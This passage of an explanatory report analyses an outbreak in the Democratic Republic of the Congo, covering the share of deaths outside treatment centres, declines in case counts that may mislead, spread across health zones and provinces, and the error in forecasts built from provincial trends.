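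Many patients never reached a treatment centre. In the week to 23 August, 171 of 302 confirmed deaths, or 57 percent, happened elsewhere, and in the three weeks to 17 November the share was 63 percent. These patients may have infected relatives and carers before anyone isolated them. The share is uncertain, since Boum put it at 97 percent for a week in August that largely overlapped with WHO's, even though both counts included deaths in ordinary health facilities.

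A rise in deaths can also cast doubt on an apparent decline in cases. In the city of Bunia, confirmed cases fell by 7 percent between two three-week periods in July and August, while deaths rose by 30 percent. WHO warned that such a fall in cases might reflect poorer detection, reporting delays or the time between a positive test and death.

The national total also combined local outbreaks that were moving in different directions. The virus had reached 13 health zones (local health districts) by 27 May, 60 by 26 August and 69 by 2 December. WHO reported the first cases in a seventh province, Sud-Ubangi, in September, and said the outbreak had reached an eighth by 3 November. The virus may have been spreading in a zone before its first case was confirmed. In June WHO said that this had probably been happening for several weeks in some newly affected zones.

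In the three weeks to 23 August, national cases fell by 3 percent from the previous three weeks. Cases fell by 13 percent in Ituri, the worst-affected province, but rose by 32 percent in North Kivu and by 122 percent in Haut-Uélé. Using these provincial figures would not necessarily have improved the forecast. If cases in each province had kept changing by the same percentage every three weeks, the national total would have reached about 17,100 by 15 November, almost 50 percent more than WHO reported on 17 November.

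Most of that error comes from Haut-Uélé, where cases rose from 54 to 120 between the two periods. Four more increases of the same proportion would have given about 2,900 cases in three weeks, roughly twice as many as the whole country was reporting in November. In the three weeks to 2 December, Ituri and North Kivu still accounted for more than 90 percent of new cases.
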